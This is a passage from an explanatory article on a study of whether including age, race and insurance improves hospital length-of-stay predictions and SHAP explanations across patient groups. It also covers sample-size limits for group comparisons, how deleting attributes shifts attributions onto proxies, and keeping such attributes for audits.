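Including age and race avoided about 35 errors overall, with 58 fewer among white patients but 23 more among non-white patients. Predictions improved for older white patients, but their explanations scored worse on comprehensiveness. For younger non-white patients, predictions got worse while both measures of explanation improved.

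The pattern was different on the second task, predicting the number of days. These figures are changes in squared error or squared prediction, scaled so that length of stay has a variance of 1.

| Group | Patients | Better prediction | Better comprehensiveness | Better sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,379 | +0.0021 | −0.0906 | +0.1914 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,197 | +0.0023 | +0.1219 | +0.2223 |
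| Non-white, over 45 | 3,044 | +0.0108 | −0.0501 | +0.3494 |
| Non-white, 18 to 45 | 717 | +0.0212 | +0.0441 | +0.3293 |
| Everyone | 13,337 | +0.0051 | −0.0550 | +0.2376 |

Here predictions improved for every group, and most for younger non-white patients, whose predictions had worsened most on the yes-or-no task. A hospital can't assume that deleting race will protect a group on one length-of-stay task because it did on another.

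The gains are also very small. Cornelis and colleagues convert an improvement of 0.002 to about 0.06 days per patient. This probably overstates the gain, because they measured squared error and the 0.06 appears to be in squared days. If so, the error of a model that is typically wrong by 5 days would fall by only about nine minutes.

The paper also proves that even when the best possible models with and without the personal attributes predict equally well for every group, the explanations can improve for some groups and get worse for others. The proof constructs cases where this happens, but doesn't show how often it happens in practice. A partial converse holds when the outcome is a simple sum of independent features plus noise: if neither measure of explanation quality changes for a group, its predictions don't improve either.

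### How many patients a comparison needs

Cornelis and colleagues also calculated a limit on what any statistical test can show about small groups. With *k* yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵏ groups, so each added attribute halves the average size of a group. They asked how often the best possible test would wrongly decide whether every group gains at least some minimum amount, ε (a different quantity from the ε of differential privacy). A coin toss is wrong half the time. For the yes-or-no task, the number of patients each group needs before the error rate can fall to *v* is at least

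m = log(1 + 4 × 2ᵏ × (1 − 2v)²) / log(1 + ε²)

For two attributes, a minimum gain of 0.2 percentage points, and an error rate of 25%, each group would need about 402,000 patients. The smallest group in the study had 696. Even with a minimum gain of 2 points, each group would need about 4,000. Cornelis and colleagues conclude that any test of the yes-or-no results at the 0.2-point threshold could be wrong more than 40% of the time.

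The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that for every patient one model is right and the other wrong. Two models with mostly the same inputs usually agree. If they disagreed on one patient in ten, the same reasoning would give about 40,000 patients per group, still far more than MIMIC-III has.

Predictions in days carry more information per patient. The calculated limit on the error rate was below 5% for prediction and comprehensiveness but above 40% for sufficiency, which had the largest apparent gains. The best-supported result is therefore that including age and race slightly improved predictions of the number of days for all four groups. The smallest of these improvements was 0.0021, just above the threshold of 0.002. Networks trained twice on the same data also differ by chance, so repeated training would be a useful check.

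### What deletion does to an attribution list

In the Medicare example, the average stay is 4 days. If the model includes age, SHAP attributes +1 day to a 70-year-old Medicare patient's age and nothing to insurance. If the developer removes age, SHAP attributes +0.8 days to the same patient's Medicare coverage. The new explanation is faithful, since the model now uses insurance. But a clinician could easily conclude that Medicare patients wait longer to be discharged, even though insurance has no effect on the stay in this example.

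A 40-year-old with Medicare also gets +0.8 days, although such patients stay a day less than average. Someone who checked the list for age discrimination would find no mention of age. In a real model, dozens of features may each carry a little of the missing information, and none would rank high enough to attract attention.

Cornelis and colleagues describe the reverse case with a model that approves loan applicants based on their credit score, income and debts. Adding a field that shows whether another bank has already approved them may leave every decision unchanged, but the explanation may then give most of the importance to that field. Deleting the field would return that importance to the other three. Attributions can change completely while accuracy stays the same, so they are a poor guide to how much the decisions depend on a deleted attribute.

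Observational SHAP can assign contributions to features the model doesn't use, so auditors who still have the removed attribute can recover part of the model's hidden dependence on it. For the model without age, it would assign the 70-year-old +0.32 days for age and +0.48 days for Medicare, which would help auditors find the proxy.

### Keeping attributes for audits only

When a developer leaves race, religion and insurance out of a model, the main argument for keeping them in a separate file is that auditors need them to calculate error rates for each group, as the MIMIC-IV and Welsh audits did. Auditors can also train a second model to predict the deleted attribute from the remaining inputs. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that few proxies remain, while one near 0.9 would show that the remaining inputs still contain much of the same information.

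A separate file still carries a privacy risk, though a hospital can limit access to it and never send it to the forecasting software. Published audits also need care, because a table that reports one missed long stay among nine women from a small ethnic group may reveal something about a person readers could identify.

The argument for removing age is weaker than the argument for removing race or religion. Age affects recovery, and removing it can worsen forecasts for people whose other features suggest the wrong age. Insurance is harder to judge. It may help predict when a rehabilitation place will be available, which a bed manager needs to know, but it would be difficult to defend postponing someone's operation because their insurer changed the forecast. A hospital might reasonably include insurance in its staffing model and exclude it from any model that affects which patients it admits.

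Auditing finds problems but doesn't fix them, and the Welsh results show that fixing them is difficult. For groups with only a few dozen long stays, a hospital would also have to combine several years of records, or pool its results with other hospitals, to tell a real difference from chance.
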